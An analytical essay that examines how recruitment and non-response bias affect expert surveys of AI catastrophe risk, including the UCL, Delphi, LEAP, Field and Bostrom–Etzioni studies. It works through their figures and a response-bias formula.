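Groups formed around worry about AI don't show what AI researchers in general think. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London surveyed a much wider population. They criticise surveys that ask for probabilities of catastrophe, especially AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which they fault for its framing and its organisers' focus on existential risk. If recruitment by worried organisers were the whole problem, the UCL survey would be a good place to look for the missing sceptics.

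The team collected the names of 165,226 people who wrote AI papers posted in an online archive between 2020 and early 2024, and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. In June and July 2024, 7,595 people started the survey, which the team reports as a 7.6% response rate. But only 5,318 finished it, and the team then removed people who hadn't given consent on the opening form, leaving 4,260 responses to analyze. Those responses came from 4.3% of the people invited, a lower share than in any of AI Impacts' surveys.

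The team offered no payment, which probably explains some of the shortfall. About 30% of those who started didn't finish, compared with about 5% of AI Impacts' respondents in 2023. O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection, since people interested in such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly, but they don't say in which direction it skewed the sample. A survey about responsibility, regulation and public involvement might well have attracted researchers concerned about bias or the power of technology companies, who may be no more worried than others about extinction.

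Respondents could answer the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and 3,718 did. The team sorted each answer into up to three categories.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk comes sixteenth in the full list, but the ranking depends on how finely the team divided the answers. Alignment and control, existential risk and disempowerment are closely related, and together they make up as much as 8.4% of answers, almost level with misinformation. Other categories could be merged too, and O'Donovan and colleagues note that nearly a quarter of answers concerned some form of misuse or careless use. However the answers are grouped, extinction is the main worry of only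 a small minority.

That doesn't contradict a median probability of 5%. A researcher who is sure that AI will flood the internet with false information, and who gives extinction a 5% chance, may reasonably name misinformation as the bigger worry. Another might name extinction because it would be so terrible, while considering it very unlikely. The 3.4% can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe, so it isn't evidence that AI Impacts' respondents were unusually worried.

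The researchers' general optimism raises the same difficulty. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of them thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51% of the public.

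The gap in worry between these experts and the members of risk panels may be smaller than it seems, because someone can expect AI to do a great deal of good and still think there is one chance in twenty that it ends in disaster. O'Donovan and colleagues describe Bao and co-authors' survey of 2,352 AI scientists, in which the largest group, about 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. A 20-year horizon also leaves out later catastrophes, which make up much of the risk in forecasts for 2100.

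The Pew Research Center weights its surveys of the public to match the population, but it left the experts' answers unweighted because it doesn't know the makeup of the whole population of AI experts. Pew says the results represent only the experts who responded. The same caution applies to the panels accused of being too worried, so an optimistic result from Pew isn't a neutral standard for judging them.

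### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries, recruited through several routes. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Most of the researchers were based at MIT and the University of Queensland. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work, so an EA funder's name can't have influenced who took part.

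The team invited people from a database of conference attendees and authors, asked participants to nominate colleagues, published a self-nomination form, and approached others through professional networks. Of the 826 people invited from the database or nominated by colleagues, 163 (about 20%) completed the survey. The other 109 panelists (40%) nominated themselves or responded to the wider outreach, so no response rate can be calculated for them.

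Every panelist needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Like the tournament's screening, this requirement selects for knowledge but also favours people who chose to work on AI's dangers.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for AI risk surveys may be more concerned than other experts. They add that panelists estimated the severity only of risks in their own specialisms, where they may be particularly concerned. For example, only 34 people claimed expertise in AI's environmental harm. Panelists gave that risk a 12% chance of catastrophic results within five years, even assuming that governments and companies took practical countermeasures.

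The panel's estimates are much higher than those of other panels. The panelists gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations carried on as they were. They put the chance at 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 at 1%, even if AI progressed rapidly.

Most of that gap comes from how the studies define catastrophe. LEAP defines it as the death of more than a tenth of humanity, over 800 million people. The Delphi study's definition required only a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The Delphi figures are also averages, which very high answers can pull well above the median, as they did in AI Impacts' surveys.

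In the same survey as the catastrophe question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts a question much closer to the Delphi team's. It asked for the chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62%, and gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance by 2031, which is within the range for the Delphi panel's five most severe risks (12.8% to 21.5%). The definitions still don't match, because LEAP required far fewer deaths and didn't count intangible harms. But when the thresholds are closer, a panel that anyone could volunteer for no longer looks much more worried than one built mainly from lists.

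### The tournament and LEAP, four years apart

The Forecasting Research Institute ran both the 2022 tournament and LEAP but relied much less on EA networks to recruit for LEAP. If EA-heavy recruitment had inflated the tournament's expert estimates, the gap between experts and superforecasters should be smaller on LEAP.

In the tournament, the AI experts' median probability of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 12%, six times the superforecasters' 2%. The institute's written summary of LEAP gives the experts' medians for such a catastrophe but no figures for superforecasters, so the same ratio can't be calculated from it.

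It does give both groups' answers for the smaller harm event. Superforecasters put its chance by 2050 at 70%, higher than the experts' 62%. This isn't evidence that better sampling has closed the gap on catastrophe, because the two groups could still disagree about that, as the camps in the 2024 adversarial collaboration did.

Comparing experts with experts is more informative, though still rough. An earlier estimate, which combined LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid progress, put the LEAP experts' probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at about 4% to 8%, compared with 12% for the tournament's experts. Progress in AI since 2022 would probably have raised most people's estimates, so it can't easily explain the lower figure. The change in recruitment may be part of the reason.

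But the institute also recruited different kinds of experts. The 12% came from AI experts alone, whereas the 277 experts in LEAP's second survey, *Wave 2* (2025), included 97 who worked at think tanks and 60 economists. If economists tend to give lower estimates than safety researchers, the median would fall even if neither panel had any bias in who accepted an invitation.

In their forecasts for 2030, however, LEAP's experts seem at least as worried as those in the institute's earlier projects. Saeri and colleagues quote estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% from those projects, including the tournament. The same rough conversion of LEAP's forecasts puts its experts' estimates at about 0.3% to 0.7%, although they had only about four and a half years left until the end of 2030, compared with about eight for the tournament's participants. Four years of AI progress may have made a near-term catastrophe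 seem more likely while the new mix of experts lowered the estimates for 2100, but we can't separate the two influences with these figures.

Progress in AI makes the gap with superforecasters even harder to interpret. Suppose LEAP's superforecasters now gave 4% and its experts 8%, so that the ratio had fallen from six to two. Better sampling would explain this, but so would new systems that persuaded superforecasters to take the danger more seriously. Even if the gap had stayed the same, recruitment might have mattered in 2022, because something else could have widened the gap since.

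### Why a gap between panels doesn't measure bias

Comparisons across panels show that groups of informed people differ greatly in their estimates. Leaders in the field of existential risk give higher estimates than researchers who publish on AI, and the gap is probably too large to come from question wording alone. Audiences who come to hear about extinction give even higher estimates. These differences would exist even if every member of every group replied.

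Two panels can share a bias that comparing them doesn't reveal, so both can be wrong even when they agree. Suppose that worried people are more likely to reply among both Summit attendees and AI authors, so that each published median is double the true one. The true medians would be 12.5% and 2.5% instead of 25% and 5%, but the first would still be five times the second.

To isolate the effect of recruitment, an organiser would have to ask the same kind of expert the same question at the same time, varying only how people joined. The Delphi study comes close, because panelists who joined by different routes passed the same screening and answered the same questions within a few months. Within each specialism, Saeri and colleagues could compare the 163 people they had invited or accepted as nominees with the 109 who came through the form and the wider outreach. If, for example, the second group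 gave dangerous capabilities a 30% chance of catastrophe and the first gave 15%, that would be good evidence that open recruitment brings in more worried people. It still wouldn't show what the 663 people the team approached who never completed the survey think.

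## Are sceptical researchers with strong credentials given too much weight?

For their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues chose specialists in AI risk over people with a forecasting record. They explain that judging 24 separate risks takes knowledge that generalists lack, and they accept that their panel's probabilities may be less accurate as a result. Most other organisers look for standing in AI research. LEAP and AI Impacts use citation counts and conference lists, which keep organisers from picking their friends but can fill a panel with people who have never examined the arguments about catastrophe.

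A researcher can earn 100,000 citations by inventing a better way to train neural networks or assembling a widely used dataset, without ever asking whether people could control a system far more capable than themselves, or whether governments would react in time if they couldn't. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who points out that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert. (Yampolskiy puts P(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, at 99%.) A regulator estimating the odds of a reactor accident wouldn't give highly cited nuclear physicists who had never studied reactor safety the same say as those who had.

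Large surveys of AI authors more or less do give sceptical researchers with strong credentials too much weight. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only about one respondent in ten had thought a great deal about smarter-than-human machines, so the median mostly reflects the views of people who had not.

Researchers with strong credentials disagree about the risk. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in the field, considers the probability of an existential catastrophe effectively zero, but Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have equally impressive records and warn that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation. The complaint is that choosing panellists by their credentials brings in people who haven't studied the question, whether they are sceptical or worried.

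### How much AI researchers know about safety arguments

Severin Field ran his survey during a fellowship at ERA, a programme in Cambridge whose fellows include AI safety researchers. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, or about 10%. Most of those he approached had published at NeurIPS. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, around 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers who had been ERA fellows.

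Participants rated their familiarity with four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The table shows the safety terms.

| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Evaluating and controlling AI systems as they grow more capable | 58% |
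| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to seek the same things, such as their own survival, whatever their final goals | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

Everyone knew something about machine-learning algorithms, and only 2% were unfamiliar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method. But around 40% barely knew the two harder machine-learning terms, so some of the ignorance about safety may be normal for specialists faced with a neighbouring subject.

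Field's abstract overstates how many respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. It reports that 21% had heard of it, but that figure counts only those who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had at least heard the name.

Field also asked participants whether they agreed that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Those who knew more about instrumental convergence tended to agree less, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in people's answers.

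Some of the other comparisons look more dramatic. Only 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well thought that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the first group had about 25 people, so 15% is about four of them.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on whether faster growth could justify the danger from AI, cites Field's survey as evidence that experts disagree partly because some have had more exposure than others to the main safety considerations.

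### The influence of a few safety researchers

Field divides his respondents into 66.3% academics, 16.3% industry staff, 9.3% safety researchers and 8.1% others. Those percentages match 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86, which suggests that his other respondents did not answer the question about their work. The safety researchers' average answers are all multiples of one seventh, so probably only seven of the eight rated the statements about risk.

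Most of the safety researchers came from the ERA fellowship. People who join such a programme generally take the risk seriously already, and they learn its vocabulary there. On a scale of 1 to 5, the safety researchers' average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff.

A few people who differ greatly from everyone else on two questions can produce a correlation between them almost unaided. If a group makes up a share *p* of the sample, and its averages on the two questions lie *x* and *y* standard deviations from the overall averages, the gap between that group and everyone else contributes

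*p*/(1 − *p*) × *x* × *y*

to the correlation. Here *p* is about 0.08, and the safety researchers were about 1.3 standard deviations below average on whether the risks are overstated. Suppose they were 1.5 standard deviations above average in their familiarity with instrumental convergence. The contribution would be 0.087 × 1.5 × (−1.3), or about −0.17, which is most of the −0.23. Among the other respondents, knowing the term would then say little about how worried someone was. Field could check this by recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers.

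He acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely than sceptics to respond. If so, the typical NeurIPS author knows even less about safety than his figures suggest. That would strengthen the complaint that credentials don't guarantee knowledge of safety, but it would also make the survey a worse guide to how knowledge and worry are related.

### Does familiarity count as expertise?

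Even a strong correlation between knowing the safety literature and worrying about AI wouldn't settle who is right, because it wouldn't show whether reading the literature makes people worried or worried people choose to read it. Familiarity with a subject can go with belief in its claims whether or not they are true. People who know the vocabulary of climate physics are more likely than others to accept that humans are warming the planet, which is true, and people who know the vocabulary of homeopathy are more likely to believe that it works, which is false. Outsiders can tell these cases apart by looking at the evidence for the claims, but in the case of AI catastrophe the two camps disagree about that evidence.

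Field also measured familiarity with terms rather than understanding of the ideas. Although 63% of his respondents hardly knew the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the term means. Many of them evidently knew the idea without its name, or found it plausible when they read it. The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could equally argue that people worry because they don't understand engineering.

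In a small experiment within his survey, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short passages. Three warned about advanced technology: one by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook; one by the computer scientist Bill Joy; and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner describing a vivid near-future scenario. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading.

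Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but too little to show that the passages had any effect. If sceptics doubted the risk only because they had never met the arguments, one would expect a larger shift. But the passages took less than five minutes to read, and only about 22 of the 87 people who reached the last part of the survey read each one. Some commenters understood the claim and rejected it. One objected that nobody can predict the future by extending a line on a graph.

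The sceptics in the 2024 adversarial collaboration had weeks to study the arguments and hardly changed their views, so some people know the case for catastrophe well and still reject it. But most of these sceptics were superforecasters, and eminent AI researchers might respond differently.

A better test would be to take a random sample of conference authors and pay half of them to spend perhaps 20 hours on the best material from both camps. If their median risk estimate rose well above the other half's, ignorance would be part of the reason for scepticism among AI researchers. If it didn't, Field's correlation would mostly reflect who chooses to read about the subject. Even a large rise wouldn't show that the arguments are correct, since false arguments can also persuade people.

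Appeals to motive don't settle the matter either, because each camp can use them to dismiss the other's opinion. Safety researchers need the risk to be high to keep their funding and status, and people who build AI profit if the public thinks it is low.

### The 2016 dispute over Bostrom's figures

Well-qualified people disagreed about the risk from AI long before the current panels. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) mentions a poll from the early 1970s of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Of those who answered a question about the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs, about half called it "negligible" and most of the others called it "substantial".

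Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey was the subject of a public argument about who counts as an expert. They asked four groups to assume that machines would one day be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
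|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 18% |
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 (65%) | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 8% |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, and they attribute the difference in response rates to participants knowing who was asking. The two conference groups were also more worried, and they supplied about two thirds of the replies. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would lower the overall mean from 18% to about 12%. The most-cited authors were therefore not over-represented, and people who knew the organisers had more influence on the pooled figure.

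The 8% for the most-cited authors is also less reliable than it looks, because it is the mean of only 29 answers. A single answer of 100% would have added more than three percentage points, and the median may have been considerably lower.

Bostrom cited the surveys in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought Bostrom had asked the wrong experts. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence polled its fellows on Etzioni's behalf. Fellows are chosen for sustained contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records that 80 of the 193 fellows (41%) answered.

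Respondents to the poll read Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, and estimated when people would achieve it. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni then argued in MIT Technology Review that few of the people who should really know considered AI a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

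Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni's poll, unlike Bostrom's survey, hadn't asked about a threat. More than half of the most-cited authors who answered Bostrom gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level machines would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, so Etzioni had counted one of the best-known people who worry about AI as evidence that experts don't. Bostrom, too, expected human-level machines later than the medians in his surveys.

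Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two surveys agree. The most-cited authors' median date for a 50% chance of human-level machines was 2050, so one would expect most fellows to put superintelligence more than 25 years away. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute described Dafoe as a research associate, which connected him to one side, but readers can check his main point against the poll's only question.

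Etzioni accepted part of the criticism. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He still thought his poll had contributed unique data, and said he and his critics differed on many details.

Dafoe and Russell were right that a poll about dates can't show whether people see a threat. But their own figure is less alarming than their title, because it combines existential catastrophe with outcomes that are merely bad overall. The most-cited authors gave an average of 13% to "on balance bad" and 8% to catastrophe, so some may have reached a combined 15% without thinking extinction likely. The quarter of fellows who answered "never" rejected the premise of Bostrom's argument, and a one-question anonymous poll that doesn't mention risk is one of the few formats likely to reach such people.

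### The view that nobody is an expert

Perhaps neither citations nor familiarity with safety arguments gives anyone special insight into the probability of extinction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this position in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They distinguish three ways to justify a probability and argue that none works for extinction from AI.

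Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, but there is no record of events like a takeover by superintelligent machines. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links size to frequency, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, which varied widely in the 2022 tournament. The middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

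Forecasters usually answer that we should trust people with good track records. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a track record can't reveal exaggeration of very rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always reports the true probability. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she vastly exaggerates the rarest risks.

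The two forecasters differ on only about one event in a hundred, and on those events the second does only slightly worse. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, the second forecaster's average loss per event is about 0.01², or 0.0001. Individual scores have a variance of about 0.1, so the random error in the average over *N* events is about √(0.1/*N*), which falls below 0.0001 only when *N* exceeds ten million. It takes about a hundred million events to be 95% confident that the better forecaster will get the better score. With the Brier score, which uses the squared distance between forecast and outcome, it takes about a trillion.

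Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that someone unsure between 0.01% and 1% has a reason to report the higher number. They also suspect selection bias, since people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI will change the world, and the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. In their view, the tournament's medians mostly reflect "how much different samples of participants fret about AI".

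If they are right, it makes no sense to argue over whether sceptics or safety researchers deserve more weight in an estimate of the true risk. An organiser could still report who believes what, but the panel's composition would then matter even more, because the result would only describe the members' opinions.

However, they set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, on the grounds that people who want to restrict AI carry the burden of proof. That is a view about policy and doesn't show that the estimates are too high. One of their readers objected that if nobody can justify an estimate of 10%, nobody can justify one in a million either. A government that does nothing about a risk has also, in practice, judged that the risk is low or that reducing it isn't worth the cost.

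Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters more than AI experts, because earlier research found that specialists forecast worse than people trained to combine diverse information. They also support forecasts of AI milestones, which can be checked against what happens. Narayanan co-wrote Murphy and colleagues' paper on LEAP, a panel that asks mainly about milestones.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

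By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's questions against events. It counts 172 questions in all, presumably because it treats parts of the same question separately. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate, which doesn't support the preference for superforecasters. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

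The groups tied overall but differed on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave in 2022 to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
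| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. But all four results depended on how quickly large language models improved, so they favour the experts less strongly than four independent results would.

The experts' lead on AI may also reflect a general tendency to expect rapid change. People who devote their careers to a technology seem to expect it to advance quickly, and AI did. On climate technology, the experts' forecasts were further off than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters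 had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

Superforecasters had also been doubtful about longer horizons. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that, at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at 3.75%. Researcher Ajeya Cotra's model, which is based on the computing power such a system would need, gave about 35% when run with the superforecasters' own forecasts of its inputs. So either they distrusted the model or they hadn't worked out what their own forecasts implied.

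LEAP's members, many of whom the institute chose for their credentials, have made the same kind of mistake. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A reader of the results replied that the test had only 15 problems, and that earlier models had together solved three, though none had solved more than one alone. GPT-5.2 solved five, so the jump was smaller than the percentages suggest.

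Another forecast was nearly overtaken before the survey closed. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI systems would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The starting point was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, the research organisation METR, which runs the test, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

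The cautious forecasters have since raised their estimates of AI's impact. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that the same people gave nine months apart on a ten-point scale of a technology's impact. Superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 and experts' by 0.20. The median superforecaster now gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expects this in 2047 if it happens by then. These answers imply a chance of roughly 40% by 2047. That is far above the 3.75% by 2070 that superforecasters gave earlier, although the questions define their milestones differently and the two groups may not be the same people.

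### Why misjudging progress doesn't settle the risk

These misses are good evidence against low estimates of catastrophe that depended on slow progress. For simplicity, suppose that AI can cause a catastrophe only if it becomes highly capable. The forecast is then the probability that highly capable AI arrives by a given date, multiplied by the probability that it causes a catastrophe if it arrives. Benchmark results are direct evidence about only the first probability.

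Sceptics should therefore react differently to rapid progress depending on why they are sceptical. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about, and a quarter of the fellows in Etzioni's survey thought superintelligence would never come. Rapid progress undermines both positions. But the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already thought highly capable AI was 90% likely by 2100. If they became certain of it and changed nothing else, their 0.1% estimate of existential catastrophe would rise to only about 0.11%.

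Faster progress could also raise the second probability, such as by leaving less time for safety research. Forecasters who were too slow to expect change in AI may tend to assume that the future will resemble the past, which would lead them to dismiss an unprecedented disaster. That suspicion is fair, but the same tendency helped the superforecasters predict climate technology better than the experts did. The institute found no correlation in the tournament between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks, which gives little support to either camp.

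The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't support the sceptics much either. If none happens by 2030, someone who gave the lowest estimate from the institute's earlier projects (0.01%) will have assigned that outcome a probability of 99.99%, and someone who gave the highest (0.35%) will have assigned it 99.65%, so their records will be almost the same.

### The missing staff of leading laboratories

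The people with the most direct knowledge of current systems are often not professors with many citations. They work at the companies that build the systems, and they rarely answer surveys. Murphy and colleagues report that 18% of LEAP's invitees worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 8% of respondents. They refer to the "top 20 AI labs", but their definition covers ten, the developers of the 20 models trained with the most computing power. By the method used earlier for EA ties, laboratory staff were about 0.4 times as likely to take part as other invitees:

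(0.08/0.18) / (0.92/0.82) ≈ 0.4.

The absence of laboratory staff could bias the panel's estimate of catastrophe in either direction. They see new systems before anyone else and may have more reason for alarm, and some joined to work on safety. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given estimates of about 10% to 25% in interviews. But employees may not share their leaders' views, and people who thought the work would probably end in disaster might not have taken the job.

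The surveys of other industry staff don't help much. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, industry staff and academics had the same median. In Field's, industry staff were the group most inclined to think catastrophic risks are overstated, but there were only 14 of them. Neither survey separates the leading laboratories from the rest of the industry.

Murphy and colleagues use weighting to raise the laboratory staff's share to 16%, so each one counts about double. Because the first survey had only around two dozen laboratory staff, a few members of safety teams could then represent many engineers with different opinions, or a few enthusiasts could represent many worried colleagues whose employers discourage them from speaking.

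## How far could selective participation move the estimate?

Eager safety researchers, absent sceptics and missing laboratory staff all distort a panel's average in the same way, and statisticians have a formula for the size of the distortion. Bethlehem, in *Working with Response Probabilities* (2020), supposes that everyone in a population has some probability of answering a survey when asked. For a survey on AI risk, it might be 2% for a busy executive and 50% for a doctoral student who enjoys forecasting. The mean answer among respondents then differs from the population's mean by roughly

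bias ≈ (*r* × *s* × *t*) / *m*.

Here *m* is the average probability of responding, which the response rate estimates, *s* is the standard deviation of those probabilities, and *t* is the standard deviation of people's answers. The correlation *r* between the probability of responding and the answer is positive if people who give higher estimates of the risk are more likely to respond. Multiplying *r*, *s* and *t* gives the covariance between the two, so the bias is that covariance divided by *m*.

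If willingness has nothing to do with people's answers, *r* is zero and there is no bias, however few people respond. The same is true if everyone is equally willing, because *s* is then zero. Bethlehem's conclusion that low response rates lead to large biases assumes that the differences in willingness stay the same size. If a spam filter blocks half of all invitations at random, *s* and *m* both halve, and the bias doesn't change.

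### A field with 14% worried experts

In an invented field, 14% of the experts are worried and give AI catastrophe an average probability of 25%. The other 86% give it 5% on average. The true mean is 0.14 × 25% + 0.86 × 5% = 7.8%. If worried experts make up 28% of the panel, its mean is 0.28 × 25% + 0.72 × 5% = 10.6%. (The 14% and 28% are LEAP's shares of invitees and respondents with EA ties, though having such ties isn't the same as being worried.)

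Bethlehem's formula gives the same result. If 7% of the whole field responds, the worried share doubles from 14% to 28% when 14% of the worried experts and about 5.9% of the others respond. The covariance is 0.14 × 0.86 × (0.14 − 0.059) × 20, or about 0.196 percentage points, and dividing by 0.07 gives a bias of 2.8 points. With only two groups, the bias is also the change in the worried group's share (14 points) multiplied by the difference between the groups' means (20 points).

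Most AI panels publish a median, which selection affects differently from the mean. If 80% of the worried experts and 30% of the others would give a probability of at least 10%, then so would 37% of the field and 44% of the panel. Both shares are under half, so the median stays below 10% even though the mean has risen by more than a third. The table shows other panels from the same field.

| Who responds more often | Worried share of panel | Mean estimate | Share giving at least 10% |
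|---|---|---|---|
| No worried experts respond at all | 0% | 5.0% | 30% |
| The others, 2.4 times as often | 6% | 6.3% | 33% |
| Neither group | 14% | 7.8% | 37% |
| The worried, 2.4 times as often | 28% | 10.6% | 44% |
| The worried, 4.1 times as often | 40% | 13.0% | 50% |

In this field, over-representing sceptics distorts the mean less than over-representing worried experts. When other experts are 2.4 times as likely to respond as worried ones, the mean falls by only 1.5 points, because the worried experts were a small group to begin with. If no worried experts took part, the mean would fall by 2.8 points, as much as it rises when their share doubles.

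Selective participation can also lower the estimate in a field where sceptics are the minority. If 14% of a group of safety researchers average 5% and the rest average 25%, the group's mean is 22.2%. A panel with twice the proper share of sceptics would average 19.4%. An organiser who adds well-known sceptics to a panel of safety staff could therefore lower its mean as much as EA recruitment would raise the mean of a mostly sceptical field.

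Only very strong selection would change the mean by a large factor. To double it from 7.8% to 15.6%, worried experts would have to be about seven times as likely to respond as the others. This assumes a 20-point gap between the two groups' average estimates and no selection within either group. If the most alarmed of the worried experts were the most likely to respond, the mean would rise further.

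A median can be far more sensitive to selective participation when opinion is almost evenly split. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 51% of respondents gave extinction or severe disempowerment a probability of at least 10%, so the median was 10%. A field divided exactly in half would produce that 51% if the more worried half were only 4% more likely to respond, for example with response rates of 10.2% and 9.8%. Random variation in a sample of about 1,500 could also produce it.

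### What the 2023 author survey can rule out

About 85% of the authors whom AI Impacts reached in 2023 didn't respond, which is high even by the standards of economics. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) reviewed papers in five leading economics journals and found that average non-response was 50% in surveys the researchers had run themselves, and the highest figure for any survey was 87%.

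A strict test assumes nothing about the opinions of the people who didn't answer. With 85% of answers missing, the population median could then be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Grace and colleagues report that 57.8% of the 2,704 people who answered the question about the long-run effects of human-level machine intelligence gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, a probability of at least 5%. That is about 1,560 people, or 8.5% of everyone the survey reached and 7% of the roughly 21,800 authors whose names the organisers had collected. Whatever the non-respondents think, the true share among those the survey reached must still be between 8.5% and 94%.

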